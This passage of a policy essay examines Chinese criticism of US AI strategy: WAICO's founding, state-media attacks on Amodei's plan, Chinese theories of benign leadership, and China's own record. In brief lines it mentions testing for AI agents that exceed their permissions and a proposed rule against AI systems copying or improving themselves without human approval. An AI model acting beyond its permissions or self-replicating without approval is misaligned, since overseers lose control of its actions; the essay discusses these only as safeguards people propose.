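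Xi Jinping presented China's alternative, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023. It holds that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies. It also asks countries to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" on military AI, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), but China could accept that request without giving up any weapon.

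In July 2025, three days after Trump published his plan for "global dominance" in AI, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. It proposed shared infrastructure, open-source software, help for poorer countries and cooperation on safety testing. According to Fudan University, Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

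Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Venezuela. The organization is outside the United Nations system (Caixin Global, 2026), but the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

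By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), and the Foreign Ministry was still promising to get the organization running. Members had already met in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's delegate asked for affordable access to computing power and models for every country. WAICO's announced aims are cooperation and training. These would partly meet that request but would not give members control over what China builds or sells.

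### Who called it a "Cold War playbook"?

Two days after Amodei published his September 2026 essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition served nobody (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

Global Times, a tabloid that belongs to the party's newspaper, had already gone further in its editorial of 13 September, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) lists the measures the editorial objected to: banning sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, pursuing companies that distil American models, and tightening security against the theft of model weights. The last objection is hard to take seriously, since any company would try to prevent theft.

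As others repeated the phrase, some attributed it to more senior sources. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) correctly credited the newspaper. The headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributed a version of it to "Beijing". Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, attributed it to Xi himself, apparently by mistake, next to a quotation from the Global Times editorial. The attribution matters because Xi was about to meet Trump, and the two governments agreed on an AI dialogue less than two weeks after the editorial.

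The Cold War comparison also appeared first outside China. The Decoder had used "Cold War playbook" in a headline about Amodei's June essay, though nobody has shown that Global Times took it from there. Chinese writers have their own reasons for making the comparison. Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* recalls CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from communist countries, including China. Today's chip controls resemble CoCom's. But the United States relaxed the limits on China in the 1980s, when the two countries were cooperating against the Soviet Union, so those limits depended on more than whether China was communist.

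Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily comparing Amodei's plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The newspaper also saw the plan as a response to Chinese competition and an attempt to keep investors enthusiastic. The plan does not exclude China altogether, since its last step includes authoritarian governments. But China would join after American companies had settled how to slow down, and Washington would keep its lead in the meantime.

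State media have also made demands that are easier to negotiate over. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in August an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV demanded, before any "substantive" talks, proof that American AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed two weeks later could supply part of that proof if China were allowed to see their findings.

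An October article in Global Times gives the most careful version of the argument. Its author directs a cyberspace research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. In July, the paper had named Shen Yi, a prominent nationalist commentator, as the institute's director. The author argues that a policy of "hegemonic preservation" treats China's progress as a threat in itself. In his account, China responds by strengthening its defences, Washington sees a new threat and adds restrictions, and both end up less secure. He also warns that the United States could use the language of arms control to make its present advantage permanent.

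A realist would recognise this as the security dilemma. The article describes only half of it, because American officials can reason in the same way about China's military and hackers. But it sensibly proposes reporting incidents, testing for AI agents that exceed their permissions, setting up emergency channels and keeping people in control of critical systems. The September dialogue and the November agreement between Trump and Xi covered some of these proposals.

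### Could a dominant power be benign?

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University calls his theory moral realism. Like other realists, he thinks that states pursue their interests and that power matters most, but he also thinks the quality of a state's leadership explains why some powerful states gain followers and others lose them. He borrows from Xunzi, a philosopher of the third century BC, who distinguished between rulers who won people's hearts, rulers who won allies, and rulers who merely seized land.

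In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), Yan sorts leading states by whether they keep their word and whether they apply the same standard to every state.

| | One standard for all | Double standards |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its word** | Humane authority | Hegemony |
| **Breaks its word** | Tyranny | "Anemocracy", Yan's term for bullying the weak and giving way to the strong |

A hegemon in Yan's sense is reliable toward its allies but applies different rules to other states. Much of the criticism of the United States after 1945 fits this description. A state with humane authority would be just as powerful, but others would trust it because it followed the rules it set for them. Yan therefore agrees with Kagan that a dominant state can be good for others, though he would disagree that the United States has been such a state.

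Yan has long argued that China must earn humane authority, first by building a society that others want to imitate. He has also urged it to form alliances, contrary to Beijing's official policy of non-alignment. But his moral realism provides little protection if the next leader is worse. Waltz and the American founders wanted checks on power because they did not expect every ruler to be good. A country with a decisive lead in AI would need such checks more than a Chinese kingdom did in Xunzi's time.

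The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to change the international system rather than find a better leader for it. *Tianxia*, "all under heaven", was an ancient Chinese name for the world as a political whole. Zhao's *The Tianxia System* (2005) proposes a world order in which nobody is an outsider, modelled on the Zhou dynasty, which took power around 1046 BC. The Zhou had defeated a much larger state and were too weak to rule its former territory by force, so in his account they had to make their order attractive to the people they ruled. The winner of an AI race might not need to make its order attractive.

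Zhao also proposes a test for institutions. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses, so a change that gives an AI leader 100 and another country nothing qualifies. Zhao asks for what he calls a Confucian improvement, in which each side can gain only if the other does too. An arrangement that gave the leader 60 and the other country 20 would pass, provided the leader could not get its 60 alone. Lead-then-share fails, however generous the promise, because the leader gains first and then decides whether to share. Like Patell and Guest, Zhao looks for a way to make betrayal unprofitable, but he does not explain how to get powerful states to accept it.

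The political scientist William Callahan objected in 2008 that tianxia could justify a new hegemony with China at the centre. Inside China, the Fudan historian Ge Zhaoguang has argued that the historical tianxia distinguished insiders from outsiders and superiors from inferiors, and that force often held it together. A dissenting country would also have nowhere to go in a world without outsiders. Zhao can answer that he is proposing an ideal and not a Chinese empire, but someone would still have to govern the system he proposes.

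Other scholars discuss AI more directly. In July 2026 Shen Yi told Global Times that American governance of AI served a few private interests, and that leadership should depend on whether the rules were fair and inclusive. Xin Qiang, a Fudan expert on the United States, told the same paper that governance should not lock in existing technological advantages. In China-US Focus, Zhang Monan, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, comes close to American critics of the industry in describing a "tech-political complex" in which right-wing Silicon Valley figures and the Trump administration jointly promote deregulation and restrictions on China.

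Some Chinese experts apply similar criticism to China. In 2022 Jia Qingguo of Peking University argued that a state that pursues absolute security makes itself less secure, and many readers took his warning to include China. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined Western colleagues in Beijing to propose limits on dangerous AI, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. They treated loss of control as a problem for every developer, including Chinese ones.

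### What holds up

Much of the evidence in the Chinese case comes from American documents or the Western press, so anyone can check it.

| Chinese charge | What supports it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The United States spies on its allies | Edward Snowden's documents, and Obama's promise to stop listening to close allies' leaders | American officials say Chinese state hackers broke into telecoms companies in dozens of countries |
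| American pressure ruined Japan's chip industry, whose world share fell from 50 to 10 percent | A 1986 agreement, and American tariffs in 1987 | Japan's share peaked around 1988 and fell over the next three decades, as South Korean and Taiwanese rivals grew |
| Washington talked Canada into detaining Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive | Canada acted on an American request, and Trump said he might intervene to get a trade deal | China detained two Canadians days later and released them when she went free |
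| American companies help to militarize AI | Science and Technology Daily cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency used Anthropic's Mythos for offensive hacking | China's armed forces are also adopting AI |
| The aim of American AI policy is to stay ahead | Amodei, Trump and Bessent have all said they want this | Staying ahead may also protect Taiwan or Japan |

The charge about staying ahead needs the least proof because American officials are open about it. Barack Obama said of a Pacific trade agreement that "we can't let countries like China write the rules of the global economy", according to Phenomenal World. After WAICO's launch, Antony Blinken, Joe Biden's secretary of state, wrote that the question was who would write the rules for AI, and that "I, for one, would prefer it to be America". They may be right to want that, but Chinese officials can support the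 charge by quoting them, without alleging a hidden agenda.

Nearly all the remedies would help China, which gains if the United States sells it chips, tolerates distillation or accepts that every country has an equal right to develop AI. This is a reason to examine the proposals closely, and Anthropic's proposals deserve the same scrutiny. Washington cannot infer China's intentions from its request for chips, because a country that wanted to dominate its neighbours would also ask for them.

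### China by the same standard

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, compared with 32 for American companies. Selling this technology does not make a company responsible for every arrest made with it, and some buyers were democracies. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman provided stronger evidence in 2023. They found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy this technology from China, particularly in years of unrest, and found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. Beijing can say that it respects each buyer's sovereignty, but that principle does not protect citizens from their own governments.

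The South China Sea is a test of whether China keeps its word as it grows stronger. In September 2015 Xi stood beside Obama at the White House and said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, which several countries claim. By 2018, according to American officials, it had put missiles on three artificial islands there. Chinese officials called the weapons defensive and blamed American naval patrols. The Philippines had won its case against China before an international tribunal in 2016, but it now faced a more heavily armed neighbour that ignored both the ruling and Xi's assurance. In June 2024 Chinese sailors carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats taking supplies to an outpost, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

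China also uses trade to punish governments that displease it. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and blocked much of Australia's coal. China gave technical reasons, such as unfair pricing, and lifted the measures gradually after relations improved. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This rule closely resembled the American rules on foreign goods made with American technology, which China had denounced for years. China suspended it a month later under a truce with Trump.

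China is therefore some distance from humane authority as Yan defines it. This does not excuse the United States, and China has not invaded a distant country to change its government, though nobody knows whether that reflects its principles or its limited reach. But anyone who rejects an American lead because the United States breaks its word and uses double standards has no better reason to want a Chinese lead.

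### A bid for influence

Americans often answer, with good reason, that Beijing's AI diplomacy is a bid for influence. China proposed WAICO, will host it and keeps the treaty documents. Caixin Global, a Chinese publication, describes the organization's launch as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. The Business Times' *Waico* points out that none of the original 29 signatories belonged to the G7 or the European Union, and argues that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. If dozens of governments train their officials in Shanghai and build their systems around Chinese models, Chinese companies will have an advantage when those governments buy more.

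But a project is not objectionable merely because it brings its sponsor influence. The Marshall Plan gained the United States a great deal of influence, and Kagan counted it as evidence of American generosity. The same reasoning must apply to China when it offers training or models that poorer countries want. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on closing the gap in access to AI. The United States supported the resolution, so it evidently saw some value in the aim.

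The United States also weakens its reply when it stays out of international AI governance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. A poor country that wants to influence how AI is governed then has to look elsewhere. Part of Blinken's complaint was that American policy kept changing and was alienating other countries, which left China to fill the gap.

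A fairer test of WAICO is whether China ever accepts a decision that goes against its interests. Members could ask for a vote on a standard that Chinese companies oppose, or for an investigation of a harmful Chinese model. Carney's middle powers would want the same of an American coalition. If China accepted an unwelcome decision, it would be doing what the United States did a few times at the World Trade Organization. China has not had to do so yet, because WAICO has barely begun.

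### When distrust is sincere

Some Chinese criticism is opportunistic. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told Capelouto that state media tend to exploit existing US debates. But the distrust goes beyond propaganda. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* found that many Chinese social media users reacted with irony when the Pentagon turned on Anthropic, which had banned Chinese-controlled companies. Beijing has also acted on its suspicions to its own disadvantage, as when it told Chinese companies to give up an Nvidia chip.

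Some of Beijing's alarm also has a basis in fact. The Next Web called Chinese suspicion of Anthropic "not imagined", partly because Amodei has described the Communist Party as the most capable threat among authoritarian governments. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* attacked a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for discussing military strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. According to the newspaper, the report's lead author acknowledged the risk of escalation. Officials in Beijing have to guess whether such a report might become American policy, much as Americans have to guess about Chinese writers who call for taking Taiwan.

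Even a mistaken belief can start a war. In the earlier example, a rival would attack if it put the chance of American domination above 30 percent. If the true chance were 10 percent but Chinese leaders believed it was 40, they would attack, which would be rational given their belief. An American president could tell them their estimate was too high, but they would have reason to doubt a government they distrusted.
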